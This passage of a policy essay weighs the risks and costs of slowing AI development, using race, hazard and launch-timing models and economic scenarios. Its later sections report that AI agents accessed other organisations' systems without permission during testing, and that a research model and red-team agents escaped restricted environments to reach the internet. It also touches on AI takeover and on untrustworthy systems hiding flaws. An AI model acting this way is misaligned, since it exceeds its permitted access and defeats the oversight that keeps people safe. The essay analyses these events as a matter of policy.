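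Mowshowitz points out that free countries collect detailed records of everyone's income, and confined people to their homes during the Covid pandemic, without turning into dictatorships. These examples show that strict rules and free institutions can coexist for a while, but they are weaker evidence about a system that might have to last for decades.

Buterin distinguishes between two kinds of pause button. One would let a few governments cut off compute to people they dislike while exempting themselves. The other, such as Plan A's threat to destroy data centres if the agreement fails, would let any one of a few powers shut down everyone's compute, including its own. The second kind is less tempting to abuse because it would be hard to use to gain an advantage over an opponent, though an unstable government might still use it.

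Naam says he would change his mind if he saw evidence that AI was advancing explosively, that people could lose control of it and that it was likely to act against them. He thinks diminishing returns make explosive progress improbable. Mowshowitz doubts that any evidence would satisfy Naam in practice, and adds that the rapid progress in *AI 2040* depends on hardware as well as software. If AI did automate its own development, Naam would have to concede that leaving companies alone no longer keeps power divided. A company that could replace its researchers with obedient machines would depend on far fewer people, and a government that took over the company would gain the same advantage.

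Advocates of delay can make their case more acceptable to people like him by limiting the controls through public records of every inspection, narrow definitions of what inspectors may search for, and an expiry date for their powers. The moratorium treaty is weakest on the last of these because it has no end date. A person who fears an oppressive state more than a misaligned AI has reason to prefer Plan A or a short slowdown to an open-ended halt, provided that officials would actually give up their powers on time.

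## Whether racing raises the danger and extra time lowers it

The case for delay depends on whether developers who race take risks they would otherwise avoid, and whether people could use extra time to make AI safer. Either could be true without the other. If rivalry makes developers careless but nobody can learn how to align a superintelligence, an agreement to slow down would postpone a disaster without preventing it. If time helps but rivalry does little harm, each company could take the time it needs and governments would not have to negotiate a treaty.

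### Why rivals might neglect safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to create the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and an upper limit, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

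Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team does not care which team wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, and with n teams that happens one time in n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss balance, at

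s = μ / (n × e)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. Extra teams raise it because a careless team is then less likely to be the one that builds the AI, while carelessness still buys it the same advantage.

The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a case where the range of capability is twice that of safety (μ = 2).

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
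|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. More knowledge usually makes it more dangerous, because teams then know when the contest is close. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team chooses a level of safety equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity. The smaller its lead, the fewer precautions it takes, and with a tiny lead it takes almost none.

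As an exception, adding teams can lower the danger when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

These results are a problem for Plan A, which would bring dozens of companies to the frontier and let them all see each other's research. In the model, both changes usually raise the risk. The best reply is that no government constrains the teams in the model. Under an enforced ceiling, a company could not pull ahead of the others by neglecting safety, so it would gain much less from it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of a dangerous race, and they expect shared discoveries to reduce enmity. If the ceiling failed, however, dozens of companies with nearly equal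 systems would start racing, knowing exactly how close they were, which is about the most dangerous starting point the model allows.

The model explains why sensible people might accept a risk they would all prefer to avoid, but it does not measure that risk. In the model, every precaution slows a company down. Some precautions also improve the product, as Tabarrok argues, and a company would take those even in a race. The model fits best for slow precautions whose absence customers would not notice, such as months of extra testing for hidden aims.

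### Loss of control, concentrated power and war

Plan A describes three main dangers of a race. The first is loss of control. The AI Futures Project says the industry has convinced itself that it can learn to control superintelligence along the way. The group expects the leading company to have only a small lead and not to use it to work on safety. This matches the model's prediction for a close race.

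The second danger, concentrated power, would remain even if a company aligned its systems. The group guesses that the heads of the leading companies understand this and carry on because each considers himself a lesser evil than his rivals or China's leader. If that is right, enmity is high, which in the model leads teams to accept more risk.

The third danger is war with rivals who fear being dominated. A fast race makes this worse because a government that sees its rival pulling ahead has little time to negotiate.

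In the podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, Kokotajlo contrasts AI with nuclear weapons to explain why a country might want to restrain itself as well as its rival. A nuclear arsenal is extremely unlikely to explode on its owner, and a president could hardly use one to become a dictator at home. But he thinks AI systems could well turn on the people who built them, and that superintelligence would be very effective in domestic politics. A government that shared his view would have selfish reasons to slow down, so the enmity in the model would matter less.

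The remedies for these dangers conflict. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging competing teams to merge, which would reduce the pressure to neglect safety but leave even fewer people in control of the result. To avoid this, Plan A allows many competitors, so it depends on the ceiling to keep them from racing.

### What the events of 2026 show

In 2026, companies' AI agents accessed other organisations' systems without permission during testing, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a planned release after internal safety tests.

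The break-ins show that leading developers ran agents they could not reliably contain. They are weaker evidence about the developers' motives. The race model would predict such failures, but a patient developer could also set up a test badly, and companies that test more will find more failures. To prove that haste was the cause, someone would have to compare companies under different amounts of competitive pressure, or the same company at different speeds.

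OpenAI's decision is evidence against the crudest version of the argument, that competitors never give up speed for safety. The evidence is limited because a company can shelve a release and still use the system internally or work on its successor, and because OpenAI found this fault in time. Kokotajlo warns that other failures may stay hidden until it is too late to correct them. Companies have a commercial reason to fix failures that customers and journalists can see, so a race is more likely to reduce the effort they spend looking for hidden ones.

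### How slowing down can raise or lower the risk

The economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University modelled the second claim, that time makes AI safer. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best AI, from 0, when AI automates the programming work in AI research, to 1, when AI reaches top-expert level. The term h(F) is the danger of having a system of that capability in use, which Gan calls state hazard. It builds up every month, even when nobody is making progress. The term k(F) × speed is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, which he calls step hazard. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and e^(−S) shrinks both hazards as S grows. Adding about 0.69 to S halves them.

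Hazards add up over time. A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a total of 0.12, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

Slowing down gives safety research more time, so developers know more when they reach each level of capability. It also exposes people to each dangerous system for more months. The total risk from moving up to each new level does not depend on speed itself, because developers still go through every level. If developers learned nothing in the extra time, slowing down would therefore make a catastrophe more likely.

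Gan sets the total hazard at full speed at 1.39, half of it from the state hazard, which gives a 75% chance of catastrophe. If developers took twice as long over every step but gained no extra knowledge, the state hazard would double, raising the total to 2.08 and the chance of catastrophe to 87.5%.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, gives a rule for when a pause lowers the total hazard. It multiplies the knowledge researchers gain in a month by all the hazard still ahead, then subtracts the hazard of standing still for that month. At the start of an 18-month climb, a month of ordinary safety research removes about 0.119 from the total hazard, and waiting adds only 0.002. The balance turns negative about 16 months in. By then the existing system is already very dangerous, and little of the climb remains for new knowledge to make safer.

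The benefit also depends on how companies use the time. If they move their research computing to safety, they learn just over twice as fast as usual, and an early month is worth more than twice as much. If they use all their compute to serve customers, they learn at half the usual rate. By Gan's rule, a month of such a pause is worth less than a quarter as much as a month spent on safety. This is a serious weakness in the first option the AI Futures Project suggested for the United States, a halt during which companies would only serve customers, although the group intended it as a stopgap.

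### From 80% to 27%

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan applies the model to a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. If both race at full speed, the modelled chance of a catastrophe is 80%. If both pause for 12 months just after AI has automated programming, and continue their safety research, the modelled chance falls to 27%. A 24-month pause lowers it to 7%, and a 36-month pause lowers it to about 2%.

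These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches top-expert-level AI. If the other country continues until it gets there too, the chance of catastrophe in a race rises from 80% to 99%, and the chance after a 24-month pause is 79%. The pause still lowers the risk, but by far less than under the first assumption.

The difference is so large partly because Gan assumes that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. The follower therefore goes through the most dangerous part of the climb with much less protection. Sharing knowledge might matter as much as time. In a version where only the leader pauses and both countries complete the climb, the risk is 94%. It falls to 62% if the follower's research is as productive as the leader's, and to 47% if the follower instead adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

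It is hard to say which assumption is more realistic. Gan gives a "defensive intervention" by the winner as an example of how the first arrival could end the danger. A country able to stop dangerous AI everywhere else would have the kind of power that Plan A aims to prevent anyone from having. In the companion paper he mentions a gentler possibility, that top-expert-level AI under human control could help align its successors. But that would protect the follower only if the follower received the help and used it.

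How long full-speed development takes also matters. If it takes 36 months instead of 18, a race carries an 87% risk, and a 24-month pause reduces that to 26%. The pause is less effective than in the 18-month case because it is shorter relative to the period of danger.

None of this covers superintelligence, because the rise in capability that Gan considers ends at top-expert level, about where Plan A's five-year hold would begin. His figures are more relevant to the early part of the plan, when governments would interrupt a race and then let capability rise slowly.

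### What Gan assumed

Gan describes his numbers as a scenario, not estimates. Three of the most important are illustrative figures from the AI Futures Project's August proposals: the 18 months, the 75% risk at full speed, and the 40% risk under regulation based on safety cases.

Gan treats that regulation as equivalent to a 12-month pause, then sets the productivity of safety research so that such a pause reduces the risk from 75% to 40%. This implies that a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The model is not evidence that a year of delay greatly reduces the danger, because he assumed this when he chose the productivity figure.

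He also assumes that half of the full-speed hazard comes from using systems and half from advancing them, and that three-quarters of it falls in the second half of the capability scale. In the basic version, lessons from weaker systems never lose their value. Many people would start from a lower risk than 75%. Gan mentions a group of forecasters who gave a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10% for extreme outcomes. If these lower estimates are right, there is less risk for a pause to remove.

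The conclusion that an early pause would lower the risk is less sensitive to these choices. With his other inputs, it holds even if safety research is only a fiftieth as productive as he assumes, because waiting adds so little risk at that stage. But this depends on the first systems in the model being nearly harmless, with a state hazard of about 0.2% a month. If systems that can automate programming could already escape human control, waiting would add more risk.

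Research productivity matters far more to how long a delay should last. In the companion paper, Gan considers a limit on the combined hazard from three companies, equal to about 1.6% a month for each. Without safety research, the hazard from just having the final system in use would be about 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If they used all available compute, each halving would take 2.9 months and the work would take at least 17 months. If their research were a seventh as productive, the work would take ten years.

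Amodei's extra year or two and Plan A's decade could therefore both be reasonable, depending on how much safety research produces, which Gan writes that nobody has measured. If it produced nothing, no delay would be long enough, and a pause would only add months of exposure to the danger.

Kokotajlo expects a long delay for reasons that do not depend on Gan's model. He thinks developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess, and perhaps repeat training runs with a different design. He also expects safe methods to be slower, and compares them to seat belts and airbags, which add to the cost of a car. He thinks it may be impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed. These expectations are plausible, and he has worked at a leading company, but they are guesses about work that nobody has done.

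### Whether safety research needs frontier systems

Grace lists an objection to early delay that many safety researchers have found persuasive. Safety work may be most useful just before someone builds the dangerous system, so developers should get as close to it as they can and then stop. A related objection is that if early work is nearly useless, a delay may do no harm but gains little.

Extra time may be more useful once AI systems are stronger, for two reasons. Researchers may need to observe a problem to study it, which is why Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023. Stronger systems could also do the research themselves. The AI Futures Project uses the second reason to argue that time late in an intelligence explosion is worth much more than time before it, because people would then have smarter AIs to help with alignment and government. It criticises fixed limits on research compute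 because most of the time they gain comes while AI is still fairly weak.

Gan tested how much such gains would change the best time for a pause. He started from the 75% risk at full speed and added one 12-month pause in which a single developer moved its research compute to safety work.

| Assumption about safety research | Best time to start the pause | Fall in risk if it starts at once | Fall in risk at the best time |
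|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity stays constant and old lessons keep their value | At once | 60 points | 60 points |
| Productivity triples and old lessons keep their value | At once | 60 points | 60 points |
| Productivity stays constant and old lessons lose half their value | Month 2 | 44 points | 44 points |
| Productivity triples and old lessons lose half their value | Month 9 | 45 points | 48 points |

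Delaying the pause helps noticeably only when stronger systems improve the research and earlier lessons also become less useful. Even then, pausing nine months later gains only three percentage points. An early pause protects people during the whole rise in AI capabilities, which largely makes up for the less productive research.

The comparison supports early action less than it seems to. Kokotajlo hopes that a billion fast AI researchers would bring far more than a threefold improvement. If stronger systems improved safety research that much, most of the useful work would happen late. All of Gan's pauses also begin after AI has automated programming, so they do not show whether a halt years earlier would help.

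It is uncertain whether AI can provide this help. Narayanan and Kapoor's case studies suggest that agents cannot yet do open-ended research. Alignment may be particularly hard to delegate, because an untrustworthy system could produce work that looks right but conceals a flaw.

Getting close to dangerous AI and then stopping also requires good timing. In Gan's full-speed scenario, AI moves through the upper half of the capability scale in the last three months, and the monthly hazard rises more than two-hundredfold from the bottom of the scale to the top. A government that stopped a few weeks late could end up with a system too dangerous to keep running.

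The AI Futures Project warns that a government planning to stop once AI automates programming might never do so. It could change its mind, or people could still be arguing about whether the moment had come when AI passed more dangerous milestones. The group is confident that strong limits would be good at about the time AI automates programming. Its members disagree about strong limits today. Some clearly favour them and others expect little or no net benefit, but they all support a moderate trial now so that officials and companies can learn how to slow down.

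Some of the preparation does not need stronger systems. Companies can protect their models from theft, governments can train inspectors, and outside assessors can practise judging risk with existing systems. Access to frontier systems matters most for research on the aims and deceptions of expert-level AI. The objection is therefore stronger against a long moratorium that keeps AI near its present level than against Plan A, which would give researchers expert-level systems for at least five years.

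People would also be exposed to danger from the systems during those five years. In Gan's companion paper, the state hazard of top-expert-level AI is 2.82 a month before any safety research. To keep the total risk of a five-year hold at 5%, researchers would have to cut that hazard by a factor of about 3,300 on average. Under his assumptions, they would need nearly eight years to learn how to do that if companies used 5% of their compute for safety, and just under three years if companies used all of it.

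## What a delay would cost

Even during a delay that worked as intended, many people would die of conditions that superintelligence might have cured. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from old age and disease. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) weighs those deaths against the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone. Kokotajlo has compared the gamble to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to the choice facing a patient with severe heart disease, between a dangerous operation and the growing danger of going without one.

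### Lives lost while waiting

Bostrom's simplest model offers only two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Suppose that people now alive can expect L0 more years without it and L1 more years after a successful launch. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it gives them an expected (1 − x) × L1 years. Launching therefore raises their expected lifespan when

x < 1 − L0 / L1

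Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. For L1, he assumes that medicine would lower the death rate at every age to that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that rate the average person would live another 1,400 years. The threshold is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%, which is still more than three times the 10% risk that Scher and colleagues call intolerable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, think a launch would almost certainly kill everyone. Even by Bostrom's calculation, anyone who puts the risk above 97% should oppose a launch.

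The comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A patient chooses to risk his own life, but whoever launched a superintelligence would also risk everyone else's, including the lives of people who would refuse to take that risk.

In practice, governments could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom's next model assumes that 1 in 40 people dies each year until the launch and that safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a constant percentage each year. The best time to launch, in years from now, is

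t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

Here p is the risk of launching today, m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (0.025 and 0.0007), and r is the rate at which the risk falls (0.105 if it falls by 10% a year). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. Roughly, people should keep waiting while another year of research would lower the risk by more than the share of people who would die that year.

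The table applies this formula to several cases.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

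The formula recommends long delays when research progresses at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting is nearly useless unless the risk is extreme, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Even after a long delay, a lot of danger remains. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the formula recommends launching once it reaches about 19%, because by then people would be dying of other causes faster than research was making the launch safer.

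The model also overstates how many people would die in the first years of a delay, since most people alive today will die decades from now. Its rate of 1 in 40 means that 2.5% of the population dies in the first year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, less than 1% of the people alive. With the real death rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year would be several years instead of eight months. This correction strengthens the case for Plan A, because it makes a delay of around a decade look much more reasonable even to someone who counts only people alive today.

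### Discounting, quality of life and the worst off

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom represents this with a discount of 3% a year. The 1,400 years then shrink to the equivalent of about 33, and the 40 years to about 18, so the threshold in the simplest model falls from 97% to 44%. The discount also lengthens the best delay, for example from 9.4 to 11.3 years when a 50% risk falls by 10% a year.

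Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. If it were twice as good, the best delay in the same case would be 6.7 years. Further improvements would change the best delay less and less. Even if life became a thousand times better, it would still be best to wait about 3.5 years, because people's main concern would be to survive until the launch and through it.

People also tend to value extra years less when they already expect many. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. Allowing for this makes the best delays longer, but not dramatically so at the level of caution he takes from health economics.

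Giving extra weight to the interests of the worst off usually makes the best launch date for strong AI earlier. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a disaster and more to gain from a cure, and many of them will not live long enough to benefit from a delayed one.

Bostrom considers an exception, the view that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but that later years add little. That view favours much longer delays, because young people would be risking the part of life that matters most. He rejects it, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. Offered a choice between a year in their current health and a shorter time in excellent health, more than two-thirds would have given up at most one month. These patients clearly valued their lives, although the study cannot show how much anyone would value a thousandth year.

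### When Bostrom would pause

In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates the years before AGI exists from any pause between that point and its full release. He assumes that safety research goes fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can first examine the real system and use it to help them. After some weeks or months, this early burst ends. Research then continues fairly fast for about a year and more slowly for several more years, after which it nearly stops. Under these assumptions, the best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years.

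The period before AGI is often worth shortening. In one of Bostrom's cases, AGI would normally take five years to arrive, but people now alive would do best if it launched 1.3 years from now. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then take more time over deploying it.

This advice follows largely from the assumption that safety research is most productive at the end. In Gan's model, where research is useful throughout, it is usually best to pause as soon as AI has automated programming.

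Bostrom would also base the length of the pause on test results. In another version of the model, developers do not know at first how dangerous the system is, and they test it each time they have cut its risk by a fifth. Systems typically go into use within a year or two if they keep passing, and later if they keep failing. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but cannot reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They help only if the people in charge act on the results.

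Plan A's hold at top-expert level resembles this pause, though Bostrom's would usually be shorter. The plan's earlier slowdown, which delays top-expert-level AI by four or five years, is harder to defend by his method. The plan's supporters can reply that expert-level AI would itself save lives during the hold. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, expects a cure for cancer by 2035 under the plan. Bostrom agrees that better medicine could justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would harm them less than waiting ten years does now. But he doubts that near-AGI systems would lower death rates quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials. A moratorium that kept AI near its present level would give up most of these medical benefits.

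Bostrom's models also assume that somebody can choose the launch date. A real pause could cause a recession, or become a permanent ban that deprived everyone of AI's benefits. Healthy, middle-aged leaders have personal reasons to put off a dangerous launch for decades, and when the date arrived, a new generation of healthy leaders might put it off again. He therefore says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

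### Counting people who are not yet born

These results count only people alive today. Bostrom chose this limit and left future generations for later work. Including them can reverse the conclusion. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction.

Suppose civilisation could flourish for another billion years. A ten-year delay would lose one hundred-millionth of that future. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save one hundredth of it, which is equivalent to avoiding a delay of ten million years. On this view, the deaths during a delay are still terrible, but losing everyone who might have lived later would be far worse.

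More research on AI cannot settle how much future people should count. People who think nobody is wronged by never being born have reason to accept a fairly early launch. Others think extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it would also prevent everything that could have followed. Someone who is unsure might give future people only a small weight, but there could be so many of them that even a small weight favours caution.

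### Losses to investors and industry

Share prices depend on the profits investors expect, so the value of AI companies could fall as soon as governments announced a credible delay. Wenger concedes this, as do Scher and colleagues.

A delay would put a great deal of capital at stake. Under Plan A, according to Hamamoto, every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power would have to account for its chips within a year. That threshold is about 2,800 H100 equivalents, worth roughly $18 million, so the world's stock in the story is about 280 million H100 equivalents, worth some $1.8 trillion, not counting buildings and power supplies.

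The plans would hurt different investors. Under Plan A, the stock of AI chips grows to 60 billion H100 equivalents by 2034, so chipmakers and builders would have enormous sales. But the leading AI companies would lose their trade secrets and face dozens of equal competitors, and data centre owners would hold assets that governments had promised to destroy if the agreement collapsed. The moratorium treaty would hurt chipmakers most, because it could limit their production, while AI companies could keep selling access to their existing models.

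Part of these losses would be a transfer. If competition wiped out a company's expected monopoly profits, its customers would pay less, and society as a whole would lose nothing. The real economic cost would be the extra output people would have produced with better AI.

The American research organisation RAND has estimated something close to this cost. It compared a world in which AI only assists people with one in which AI works autonomously and can replace them. Annual growth was higher in the autonomous world by 3.8 percentage points on average, with a median difference of 2.6 points. Over ten years, this gap would make the economy roughly 30 to 45% larger. RAND treats its results as an upper bound on the possible gains because it assumed that developers would make autonomous AI safe.

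Workers might see little of that gain. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), an Anthropic Institute working paper by the economists Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, includes an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. In that scenario, American GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI. Income from capital is 81% higher, but total income from labour hardly changes, according to Qazinform's *AI could boost U.S. GDP by up to 32% by 2030*. Overall unemployment reaches 11.9%, and wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than without AI.

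In that scenario, a delay would cost shareholders most and benefit many office workers. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers equal to about 9% of GDP could protect cognitive workers' incomes and still leave everyone else much better off. They add that no government has ever compensated people on that scale for a change in technology. They present the scenario as a possibility to explore and don't give it a probability.

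### Plan A's promise of rapid growth

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, American GDP grows by about 50% in 2032 despite the slowdown, and Alexander mentions growth rates above 100% later. According to a footnote to the plan, which a reader quotes on the project's blog, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. That is an average of 70% a year.

Such figures are based on the idea that the number of workers normally limits an economy. If AI systems and robots can do most jobs and also build more robots and data centres, a larger economy produces a larger workforce, which makes the economy grow faster. In Hamamoto's summary, machines do about 20% of all work by economic value in 2032 and about 85% in 2035. The share of people with paid jobs falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038.

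Most of the fees companies pay for permits to use compute and robots would go to American adults as a citizen's dividend. Accounts of its size differ. Alexander gives $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. Hamamoto, who reread the plan in October, gives $45,000 in 2032, about $1 million by 2035 and an income floor of $10 million by 2040, in 2025 dollars. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* takes the same three amounts from the plan. The group has revised the plan several times since July, which may explain the difference. The figures Hamamoto and Benzinga share are safer to use.

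A dividend of $1 million for each of about 270 million adults would cost $270 trillion a year, roughly nine times US GDP in 2025. The authors said they were unsure of the exact numbers and confident only that AI would transform the economy. They also expect manufactured goods and intellectual work to become very cheap and land to become more expensive, so $1 million would buy less housing than it does today.

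People outside the United States would receive far less, on average $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. The authors call this gap a concession to political reality and do not consider it fair. The gap weakens the argument that speed helps the worst off, since most of the world's poor live in countries that could not count on an equal share of the money or the medicine.

Growth at this rate would also be dangerous. Alexander calculates that if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years, and America could then easily crush China. The plan therefore confines AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all the parties can monitor.

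### Economists' doubts

Most economists expect far less growth than this. The US Congressional Budget Office assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade, according to the economists Dynan and Elmendorf (2026), and Cowen expects an extra half point of economic growth. But *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the fastest scenarios in a survey of economists, technology workers and forecasters could bring American growth unseen since the Second World War.

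| Source | Situation | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | Official US assumption for the coming decade | 0.1 points a year more productivity growth |
| RAND | Autonomous AI instead of assistive AI | 3.8 points a year more, on average |
| Korinek and colleagues | Extreme scenario | 15.4% in the year to 2030 |
| Plan A | Verified slowdown | About 50% in 2032 |

In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) finds Plan A's economic argument weak even if one accepts the plan's view of the technology. He suggests that one plainly absurd premise may justify treating a whole scenario as absurd. That goes too far, because inspectors could count chips just as well in an economy growing by 3% a year. But his doubts about the economics matter for the dividend, which depends on faster growth, and for the plan's claim that people would give up little by waiting.

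EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a bet on whether American output per person will rise by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against. One bet is weak evidence, but it suggests that even people who take rapid growth seriously think it unlikely on Plan A's schedule.

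If the sceptics are right about every kind of AI, the dividend would never reach such sums, but people would also lose little from a delay. Plan A looks worst in an intermediate case, where expert-level AI adds only a few percentage points to growth but superintelligence would have added far more. People would then get neither the abundance promised under the slow path nor the benefits of the fast one.

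### Other catastrophes

Alexander argues against a very long delay partly because advanced AI might help prevent disasters such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Bostrom cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argues that humanity may be in a "time of perils", in which it has the technology to destroy itself but too little wealth to spend heavily on protection. If so, faster growth could improve the odds of long-term survival even if it raised the risk for a while.

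Bostrom also summarises Binder's 2021 model of when to stop waiting. It compares the one-off risk of launching superintelligence with the risk of some other catastrophe, which builds up every year before the launch. Under the model, people should keep waiting until another year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch by a proportion no greater than the yearly chance of such a catastrophe.

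The next table applies this rule to a launch whose risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year. It assumes that a successful launch ends the other risks. The yearly risks are illustrations, not estimates.

| Yearly risk of another catastrophe | Equivalent risk over a century | Best delay | AI risk accepted at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 29 years | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 14 years | 4.5% |
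| 1% | 63% | 8 years | 8.7% |
| 2% | 86% | 2 years | 16% |

A ten-year delay is best when the yearly risk of a catastrophe other than AI is about 0.8%. For someone mainly concerned with extinction, that estimate would be very pessimistic, since most wars and epidemics, even nuclear wars and pandemics, would leave survivors who could rebuild. Someone who thinks the risk is lower should want to wait longer, as long as the agreement to delay held. Faster safety research shortens the wait. If the risk from AI halved every year, even a 0.1% yearly risk of another catastrophe would favour launching after about seven years.

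These other risks would also change during a delay. Bostrom warns that systems just short of AGI could spread the ability to make biological weapons, fill the world with autonomous drones or set off a major war. Any of these would be a reason to keep the pause short. Governments can also reduce such risks. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, would make an engineered pandemic less likely. Each such reduction would give alignment researchers more time before further waiting did more harm than good.

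## What happens if only careful companies or countries slow down

Most estimates of the losses from a delay assume that everyone waits, but one company or government might stop while others carry on. Critics object that voluntary restraint only takes the most cautious developers out of the lead, and somebody else then builds the same dangerous system at about the same time. They argue that the risk stays the same, or rises because the new leader takes fewer precautions.

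Suppose three companies are equally likely to build a dangerous system first. The chance of disaster is 10% if either of the two careful companies builds it first and 40% if the third does. The overall risk is the average, 20%. If one careful company drops out, the risk rises to 25%, and if both drop out, it rises to 40%. If all three companies took the same precautions, one dropping out would not change the risk.

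This example leaves out time. Rivals copy from one another, so when a leading company stops, the others lose a source of ideas and may need longer to reach the dangerous level. Safety researchers can use the extra time. The careful company can also resume work before anyone has overtaken it. Whether stopping backfires therefore depends largely on how far ahead the company is and how long it stops.

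### Pledges and pauses by companies

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its main safety rules. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This condition makes sense for a single company that accepts the objection. But if every leading company adopted it, at most one of them could pause, and in a close race none would. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers also take the fewest precautions when the race is close.

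Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some work after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which developers let a model practise tasks and reward it for success.

| Company | Date | Length | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Announced 18 August | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release |
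| OpenAI | Ended 28 August | Unclear | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning |
| Anthropic | Announced 31 August | Several weeks | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's first pauses followed an attack in which its models hacked Hugging Face and four unnamed services. The company used the time to secure and test its research environments and expand its monitoring. It then resumed smaller training runs but kept the largest one on hold, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

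The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to try to escape from its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October.

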